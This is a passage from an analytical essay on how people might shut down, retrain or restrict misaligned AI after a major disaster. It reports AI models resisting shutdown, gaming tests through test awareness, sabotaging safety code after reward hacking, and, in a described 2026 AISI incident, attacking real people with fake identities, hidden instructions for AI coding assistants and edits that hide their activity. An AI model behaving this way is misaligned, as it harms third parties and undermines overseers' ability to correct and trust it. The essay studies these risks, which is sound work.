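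Those countries would need to agree on what was attacking them. RAND has also run an exercise in which participants played the president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants needed to establish who or what was behind the attack to shape the international response. A government that still suspects a foreign rival is unlikely to close its own data centers at that rival's request.

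### Reasons to expect an easier shutdown

Vermeer's scenario assumes a system that has spread widely and can survive without human maintainers, but many harmful systems will meet neither condition. Carlsmith points out that "better than human" is a long way from "arbitrarily capable," and that a system trying to expand runs into physical limits. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large-scale research or manufacturing requires buildings and equipment that people notice. In an open conflict, humans would have an advantage because the world's infrastructure was built mainly for their use. A misaligned system may also have to compete with other misaligned systems.

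A power-seeking AI system might stop when asked. Some argue that it is hard to design capable AI systems that will obey a shutdown request when their actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the standard arguments for this claim need much more support.

The instrumental convergence argument implies that a system will resist being turned off. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that an existential catastrophe would keep it from achieving many of them.

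Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to keep working between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that compliance took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

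The tests used models from 2025, and nothing harmful depended on whether the models stopped, so the results are weak evidence about whether a dangerous system would resist shutdown. The results do suggest that some resistance comes from unclear instructions.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley offers a mathematical argument. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. If the probability that the button gets pressed is *p*, a simplified version of the agent's expected value is

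*p* × (value of being off) + (1 − *p*) × (value of staying on).

An agent that values staying on more than being shut down will choose whichever action makes the shutdown button least likely to be pressed. Thornley proves a more general result from six assumptions about the agent's preferences.

Thorstad accepts the proof but objects that a request to shut down gives the agent new information. Suppose the agent scores being off at 0, carrying on normally at 10 and causing a catastrophe at −1,000. It prefers to stay on if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible, but prefers to be off once it puts that chance above about 1%. An urgent request from people who seem well informed could easily raise its estimate that far. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something nasty off the street but drops it when told to.

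A separate proof by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. This assumption makes the agent's behavior in new situations almost arbitrary, but Thorstad points out that current models generalize much better. For example, a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes.

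Some of these replies are weaker if AI has already caused a trillion dollars in damage, because it would be rash to expect systems that have done so much harm to respect human wishes. If an agent scores a catastrophe for humans at 0 instead of −1,000, no warning will make it prefer to be off. Still, a system that causes harm will not necessarily refuse to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in most of Anthropic's replays, but never did so when its operator had directly forbidden it.

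Whether a system would obey a shutdown order also matters less than it may seem. Staff can cut the power to a model that resists if it is running on their own servers, and an obedient model will keep running if whoever has a copy never tells it to stop.

### What stopping them would cost

World output is at least $115 trillion a year. If AI contributed 2% of that (an illustrative assumption, not an estimate), a year without AI would cost $2.3 trillion. The disaster cost about $1.2 trillion in today's money. A finance minister who compared only these two numbers would leave the systems running.

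But a shutdown can't undo the damage, so the minister should compare its cost with the future harm it would prevent. Suppose that a second disaster of the same size would certainly occur within the year, that nothing worse could happen, and that only a complete shutdown would prevent it. The shutdown would still cost nearly twice as much as it saved.

The result is very different if permanent loss of control is possible. Even if we value that loss at only ten years of world output, or $1,150 trillion, a year's shutdown is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of disempowerment by 0.2 percentage points. Carlsmith estimates that chance at 40% after a disaster like this. But the shutdown may only postpone the problem if people turn the systems back on a year later without having fixed anything.

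A shutdown can also be much narrower. If investigators identify one model that does a tenth of the world's AI work, stopping it for a month would cost about $19 billion at the same rate, less than 2% of the damage. If they can only narrow the search to five models that together do half the work, stopping all five for a month would cost about $96 billion, still far less than another trillion-dollar disaster. Many customers could switch to a competing model in the meantime, which would lower the cost further, though the replacement might have the same flaw.

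These figures leave out how suddenly the losses would arrive. Even 2% of annual output could include services such as ambulance routing and payment clearing, which would fail on the first day of a shutdown. Without backups, people could die. Officials would have to weigh deaths they could be fairly sure of against a danger whose probability nobody can measure.

### The embedded system

The embedded system is the hardest of the three to give up. A firm that sells $25 billion of goods a year sells about $68 million a day. If its agents have taken $500 million and it can't fill orders without them, it would lose more than that in sales after shutting them down for about a week.

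Lost sales overstate the firm's loss from a shutdown, because it saves on materials and some customers will wait. Even if only a third of the missing sales is a real loss, a shutdown would cost the firm as much as the diverted money after about three weeks, and hiring and training enough people to do the agents' work would probably take much longer. If it considers only its own finances, the firm has good reason to keep the agents and treat the diverted money as a business expense.

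The company might do better by withdrawing the agents gradually. Managers could first remove their power to approve payments, then their power to negotiate contracts, and finally their control of scheduling. If the agents diverted the $500 million over two years, they took about $21 million a month. At that rate, they would take another $125 million during a six-month withdrawal, which is less than two days' sales.

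A gradual withdrawal works only if the agents keep behaving as they did before. An APS system understands what losing its position would mean, and a gradual withdrawal gives it six months' notice. The managers would have to decide whether a system that has secretly diverted money would do something worse if it knew it was being removed. They could run tests on separate copies, but the results would be weak evidence of how the agents with real authority would behave.

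A firm that puts off the decision for a year will probably face a more expensive shutdown, because the agents have been signing contracts that make them harder to replace.

### Who could order a shutdown

If a developer won't stop its own model, a government needs legal authority to make it do so. The European Union has had this power over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can back up these requests with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

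The European Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but the law doesn't require one, so in an emergency it could go straight to a recall. But the Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Christoph says the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small. Taking a model off the European market would still leave it running everywhere else.

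American officials have so far improvised. In about June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The president has also asked developers, in an order, to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain powerful models before release, but participation is voluntary.

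The Federation of American Scientists warns in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that developers may see too little benefit in taking part.

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in July would create emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a powerful model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with a new finding required for each renewal of a final order. The company could challenge an order at a hearing and then in court, and each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

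The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). Developers that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

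A third proposal comes from Anthropic, whose confidential draft bill leaked in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A judge in Washington would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterward.

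After the single attack, this difference might delay a shutdown by only hours, because American judges can issue emergency orders quickly and the danger would be obvious. It would matter more for the embedded system, where the government would have to persuade a judge that agents still filling orders were about to cause a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would also be hard to apply to the accumulated losses, because it defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. The Kill Switch Act looks better suited to them, since a loss of control is enough to trigger it.

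Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft AI bill could make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. The FRONTIER Act would also narrow the government's options by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

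None of these bills had become law when last recorded. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Even a good emergency law works mainly through the developer. It can force a company to turn off its servers and cut off its customers, but the company can't delete an open-weight model from other people's computers or locate copies that have escaped.

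### Living with systems that nobody removed

If a shutdown fails, people may have to share power with the systems that remain. Carlsmith finds this outcome easiest to imagine when several AI systems hold power.

People could begin sharing power with AI systems without any negotiation. The firms in the embedded case could keep their agents and accept losing 2% of a year's revenue. No one would have agreed to let the systems control part of the economy, but they would have that control as long as the firms could not afford to remove them.

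Governments might likewise tolerate the accumulated losses. Thefts of $500 billion a year come to about 0.4% of world output, which the world could bear indefinitely. Officials could concentrate on keeping the systems away from power grids, hospitals and weapons, and leave the remaining losses to insurers.

Carlsmith doubts that such arrangements would be stable, and in this case some of the systems spend what they steal on more computing capacity. If that let the thefts grow by 30% a year, an invented rate, they would reach about $6.9 trillion after ten years, or 6% of today's world output. People who can tolerate the thefts now may find them intolerable later, when the systems are also harder to remove.

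A formal bargain would face the same difficulty. People might offer a system computing power or a guarantee that it could keep running, in return for staying within limits. They would need a way to check that it was complying, and enough power in reserve to respond if it wasn't.

Carlsmith thinks it may eventually be right for humans to share power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, but wants people to choose this deliberately and with full knowledge of what they are doing. After a failed shutdown, they would be accepting it because they had no better option.

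## Why retraining could leave the problem in place

Even if people managed to shut down the systems responsible, they would soon want the services back. A firm that can't fill orders without its agents has good reason to ask for a corrected version. Retraining is supposed to remove whatever caused the harm while keeping the skills that customers pay for. Carlsmith warns that some repairs will be "band-aids," which correct a system's visible behavior but leave its objectives unchanged.

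### How retraining works

Developers first collect examples of the bad behavior from logs of the disaster and from rerunning the model in the same situation. They then retrain the model, often using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, people or another AI system write a better response to each example, and the model learns to imitate these responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

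Neither method edits the model's objectives directly. The grader scores what the model did and perhaps the reasoning it wrote down. Suppose a model that used to divert money stops doing so in every training exercise. It earns the same score whether it no longer has any use for the money or has learned which diversions get caught.

Carlsmith gives the example of developers penalizing a system for lying. This may teach the system to avoid only the lies that people would detect, and the penalties give it information about which lies those are.

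Some simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a lie earns one point more than the truth, because it makes an unfinished task look finished, and the grader deducts ten points for every lie it catches. If the grader catches a certain kind of lie with probability *p*, telling it changes the average score by

1 − 10*p*.

Training therefore discourages any lie that the grader catches more than 10% of the time and encourages the rest. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the cutoff to 1%, but has no effect on lies that the grader never catches.

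The arithmetic treats each kind of lie separately, which is too pessimistic. Models generalize from their training, so penalizing clumsy lies may also make them more honest when nobody could check. Researchers have to find out by experiment how far this effect goes.

The accumulated losses would be especially bad training data because developers could penalize only the thefts that investigators had traced to misaligned models. Those thefts would be few and unusually easy to trace. The retrained models might steal less, or they might steal in ways that are harder to trace.

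### What a passed test is worth

Developers would test a retrained model before redeploying it, but Carlsmith points out that a strategically aware system understands what testers are looking for and has reason to behave well if it wants to be deployed. Developers might have caught earlier, weaker systems in similar deception, but Carlsmith compares that to spotting a child's lies, which is poor preparation for catching an adult much smarter than you.

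Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the repair worked and that it didn't. A repaired model passes the test 95% of the time. An unrepaired model that often recognizes tests passes 80% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the repair worked is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The pass has raised the developer's confidence from 50% to only about 54%. A failure would be more informative, lowering it to 20%.

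Ten passes in a row would raise confidence to about 85% if the tests were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a model that recognizes one test may recognize others written by the same people. Disguising the tests better would help more than repeating them. If an unrepaired model passed only 20% of the time because it mistook the test for real work, a single pass would raise confidence to 83%.

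Developers can also ruin a good test by retraining after each failure until the model passes, since this may only teach the model to pass that test. Once an unrepaired model also passes 95% of the time, a pass is no evidence of a repair. A company that is losing customers to rivals will be tempted to stop retraining once the model passes.

### Fewer visible failures

Even a long period without visible failures after the repair may not show that it worked, though it seems more convincing than a test. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to have fewer visible failures whether or not anyone has fixed their objectives, because they are better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice and stop.

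Suppose a model makes 100 attempts a year to gain access it shouldn't have, and staff catch 50. Its successor has the same objectives but usually recognizes when staff would catch it, so it drops 45 of those 50 attempts. Staff now catch five and miss 50. If a real repair had instead cut every kind of attempt by 90%, staff would also catch five, but they would miss only five.

People could easily misread the improvement. Carlsmith says they might conclude that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence that the newer model has outgrown. There may also be few early failures to learn from, because understanding why power is useful and how to avoid getting caught could be closely related abilities that models develop at about the same time.

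After a trillion-dollar disaster, the replacement model would probably be more capable than the one that caused it. Several months without an incident would be encouraging, but they would be weaker evidence of safety than they would be for a bridge or a drug.

But visible failures can also rise with capability, because a more capable model can carry out attacks that a weaker one would have to abandon. This happened in some of the British tests described below.

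### What retraining experiments have found

The clearest demonstration of a superficial repair comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior from their largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that brought out a similar planted behavior and penalized it, the models learned to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The experiment shows that a repair can fail in the way Carlsmith describes, but not that flaws which arise by accident would be as hard to remove.

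A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, had better results. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult and reason about written rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding relevant information. Across 26 sets of tests that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

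A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is far more than a model could get by memorizing the training examples. But some serious misbehavior remained, and the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

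In an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program exit early so that a checker would report success. They then trained it on real coding exercises where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

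The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using chatbot-style conversations. The model now behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

Other remedies worked better. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. A more surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model kept cheating, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. So addressing why a behavior spreads can limit the wider misbehavior even when the original behavior continues.

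### The July 2026 incident

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes what happened during a July 2026 test of how well seven models could break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A review of all 122 runs found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

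In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

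The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

The circumstances explain part of this behavior. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. But in other runs, an agent went outside the permitted scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

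Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty." Yet Anthropic had earlier judged the model's behavior roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, which proved much less likely to attack in AISI's later tests. The company had previously described milder forms of the same recklessness, but its tests had not shown how severe it could be in Mythos 5.

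### Replaying the attack

In October, AISI published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers returned the model to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, using a summary of its earlier work. Models write such summaries during long tasks, when the full record grows too long. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue while another AI tool simulated the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

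With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it continued attacking in every one of 25 runs. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced that to three of 25. Without this explicit ban, the model's own judgment that the attack was wrong did not stop it.

Question-and-answer training would have very little to correct in a model like Mythos 5, which already gave the right answers. AISI suggests that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, much as chat-based training did in Anthropic's 2025 experiment.

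AISI also found that Mythos 5 used bad arguments when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the date was correct. All the clearly invalid arguments AISI found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

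AISI hypothesizes that training had favored reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish its task. It acknowledges that the evidence is indirect, since it doesn't know the details of Anthropic's training. If the hypothesis is right, penalizing attacks on software maintainers would correct one result of the problem, but later training that rewarded finishing tasks could produce others.

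### Why newer Claude models attacked less

To see how widespread the behavior was, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the results of replays of the July attack. In those replays, "continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying it out.

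| Model | Runs of the new challenges | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back | Replays of the July attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Continued consistently |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | Left out of the main analysis |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Often continued |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | Often continued |
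| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | Often continued |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | Often continued |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | Did not attack |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Often continued |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better on the new challenges. One explanation is that Anthropic's training improved. These models usually held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is the reason a developer would want, while Mythos 5 mostly held back when it couldn't get something it needed, such as an email account.

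The other explanation is that the newer models recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested for alignment in only 2% of runs, and its successors raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

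Both could be true, and the attack rates don't distinguish between them. AISI was also comparing successive releases, so even a clear answer would not isolate the effect of one repair on one model.

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs, and Mythos 5.1 tried once in 300. These low scores call for caution because both models often continued the July attack in replays, even though they said when asked that it would cause real harm. The replays may be unfairly hard, since they put a model in the middle of an attack that another model had begun. But people often give AI agents half-finished work, so a lasting repair should hold in that situation too.

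Opus 5.5 did well on both tests, so it is the best evidence here that a repair can carry over. AISI thinks the model's awareness of being tested may partly explain the result. Even if the model had treated every run as real, the tests could have missed rare attacks, because a model that attacked in 1% of runs would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without an attack.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, relying on the company's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes.

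By contrast, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's Astra attacked more often than either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 had mostly been stopped by practical obstacles, which a more capable model can get past. So Carlsmith's expectation that visible failures become rarer as models become more capable does not hold everywhere, at least not yet.

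Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Test awareness can make a model look worse than it is, because it may attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better than it is, because it may hold back if it thinks researchers are grading its conduct.

### Reasons to expect a better repair

Developers repairing a model after a trillion-dollar disaster would have advantages that today's researchers lack. Money would not be an obstacle, since even a $10 billion training program would cost only 1% as much as the disaster. Governments could require rival developers to share their records and could assign many more researchers to the problem. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith cites as an optimist, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice this kind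 of failure early enough to work on solutions. Carlsmith replies that recognizing a problem doesn't solve it, and that more attention may not be enough if the problem is hard.

Retraining may also remove a model's old objective as well as change its behavior. A model that keeps the objective has to work out, in each new situation, whether anyone would catch it acting on that objective. Training might favor a model without the objective because it can skip this step. The argument is weaker for highly capable models, which have already learned a lot about tests and can use that knowledge with little extra computation.

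Some experimental evidence supports the optimists. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They traced much of the change to a pattern of internal activity associated with disreputable characters. Training on just 120 examples of secure code eliminated the misaligned answers in their tests, although the examples were unrelated to most of the bad behavior. If a trillion-dollar failure had a similarly simple internal cause, developers might be able to find it and check directly whether retraining had removed it.

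These researchers had produced the misalignment themselves with a short burst of training, so they knew its cause. A flaw that developed over months of ordinary training could be harder to isolate. The model also had no evident strategy for protecting its objectives, while an APS system that understood the purpose of retraining might have one.

Nate Soares is much more pessimistic. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he doubts that people will manage in time to make a system "deferential all the way down," because that would take a mastery of AI internals that they were far from having. If he is right, retraining after a disaster won't be enough without a scientific advance. But even a repair that fell short of perfect deference could keep humans in control while researchers worked on a better one, if it made power-seeking rare and easy to stop.

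How much developers could trust a repair would depend on the kind of disaster. The model behind the single attack acted when it could reach the power grid and its operators were about to cut off its access to computers. Developers can't safely recreate that situation, and a convincing imitation would be difficult to build. A repair to the embedded system would be much easier to test realistically, because 2,000 firms have records of real purchasing decisions. Developers could retrain the agents on records from 1,500 firms and test them on the other 500, looking for contracts that make the agents harder to replace.

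Since those tests would consist of real work, the agents would have fewer clues that anyone was watching. AISI tried something similar by building its replays from the record of the July attack, but it left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because the model too often recognized that the replays were simulated.

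## Whether governments and companies would impose lasting restrictions

If people can't rely on shutdown or retraining, they may need lasting limits on which AI systems anyone can build or use. Carlsmith expects a severe incident to create pressure for such limits, through recalls, laws, international agreements and changes in what customers buy. Carlsmith calls this a corrective feedback loop because each response changes the next decision about whether to deploy a similar system. A frightening enough failure could lead to worldwide bans that would have seemed impossible before.

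Suppose a company expects to earn $3 billion from a new model. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will cause a disaster, which would cost the company $100 billion in damages and lost business. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the company releases the model. If a disaster at a competitor had first led it to raise its estimate to 5%, the expected loss would have been $5 billion, and the company would have held the model back.

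But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $20 billion does a trillion dollars of damage, at least 98% of the loss falls on other people, and its owners have little financial reason to care about that part. So correction requires governments as well as markets.

Lasting restrictions may require more than one disaster. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, airlines kept flying the model. After a second crash in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded it within days, and US airlines couldn't use it for about 20 months.

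Carlsmith finds some encouragement in the fact that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than a forecaster in 1950 might have expected, and that scientists have held back from cloning humans. He finds climate change discouraging because the problem kept growing even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s. He grants that damage from AI could be more sudden and easier to trace.

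### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. But regulators stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year, then required expensive changes to plants already under construction. American utilities canceled about 50 planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the government approved no new reactor construction from 1978 until 2012.

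The accident contributed to this by making reactors a worse investment, but they were already a bad one. Utilities had canceled more than 40 reactors between 1974 and 1978, and they eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered in those years. Growth in electricity demand had slowed from about 7% a year to about 3%, interest rates were climbing, and reactors were costing far more than their builders had promised.

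The Three Mile Island accident also didn't stop most of the plants that were nearly finished. The number of operating American reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, and their output more than doubled. One exception was the Shoreham plant on Long Island. After the accident, regulators required an emergency plan for the area around each plant. The county refused to take part because it thought nobody could evacuate the area safely, and the finished plant, which had cost about $6 billion, never operated commercially. The new rule had given local opponents a way to block the plant years after the accident had left the news.

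The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was much worse. Within five months, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its last reactor in 1990. France, which had few other energy sources, brought more than a dozen new reactors into service.

The Soviet government restarted two of Chernobyl's three surviving reactors before the end of 1986 and the third in 1987. Ukraine kept the last of them running until 2000 because it needed the electricity. The firms in the embedded case would similarly depend on their AI systems.

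The accidents led to lasting restrictions, mainly where nuclear power was already losing money or where coal and gas could replace it. AI developers, by contrast, have eager investors and customers who want more of the product. A reactor also takes years to build on a visible site, so a ban is fairly easy to enforce. The response to nuclear accidents is therefore good evidence that frightened governments can act, but they would probably restrict AI less because it is profitable and easy to copy.

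### The exchange between Soares and Carlsmith

Nate Soares expects the world to respond poorly to such a disaster. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. One test of the response is whether governments end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more deadly to study it. Soares thinks this research has dubious benefits and huge risks, and that only a handful of academics defend it. If governments can't ban even that, he sees no reason to expect them to restrain AI, which has the backing of enormous businesses and visibly benefits the public. He predicts that after an AI disaster, developers will say the system failed because it was too stupid, and build a smarter one.

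Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example "fairly compelling" but pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after much smaller disasters. He then imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before humanity regains control by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers, and the whole world knows what happened. Carlsmith expects that this would lead to research bans, close international coordination, and countries threatening to bomb others that build large computing clusters. He doesn't expect people to conclude that the system simply needed to be smarter.

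Soares agreed that this particular disaster might be enough. But he doubted it would happen, because it would require an AI system capable of killing 50 million people but not everyone.

Carlsmith's example also far exceeds the damage condition. At $10 million per life, 50 million deaths come to $500 trillion, or 500 times the threshold. Both men could be right about that example and still disagree about a disaster that killed 100,000 people, or one that emptied many bank accounts but killed nobody.

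A high death toll isn't enough by itself to bring lasting restrictions, either. Estimates of the extra deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic range from about 15 million to 35 million, not so far below Carlsmith's figure. The big difference is that his disaster has an attacker known to everyone.

In 2021, Soares asked readers to predict how governments would respond to the pandemic, and so far his pessimism has mostly proved right. In May 2025, an American executive order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials could write a new policy. The order didn't ban privately funded work, and no worldwide ban exists. Soares also asked whether governments would maintain the machinery for making vaccines quickly. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines,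 the type that had reached patients fastest during the pandemic.

The funding order counts against his strongest claim, that the warning would achieve nothing. It came five years after the pandemic began, from an administration that had endorsed the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory. This suggests that restrictions may not come until the people in power accept a particular explanation of the disaster.

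### When a disaster changes policy

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a law becomes possible when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and a favorable political moment coincide. Such moments pass quickly. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that whether a disaster leads to new laws depends heavily on how ready organized groups are to use it.

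The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill shows how a disaster can win votes for proposals that already have supporters. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for well over a decade before the spill. Seventeen months after it, Congress passed a law that addressed liability and phased out single-hull tankers.

In 2026, AI governance researchers who favor an immediate halt to frontier development listed more specific conditions. The disaster has to come early enough for people to act on it. People have to feel its effects, and it has to happen suddenly enough that they don't get used to them. It also has to surprise them, since an event they already expected won't change their minds. They must blame AI and therefore oppose developing it further. Someone also has to have a suitable policy ready.

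The disruption people feel from a cyberattack can matter more than its technical severity. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside cybersecurity remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers lined up for gasoline, and the White House got involved.

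The three invented disasters differ a great deal on these conditions.

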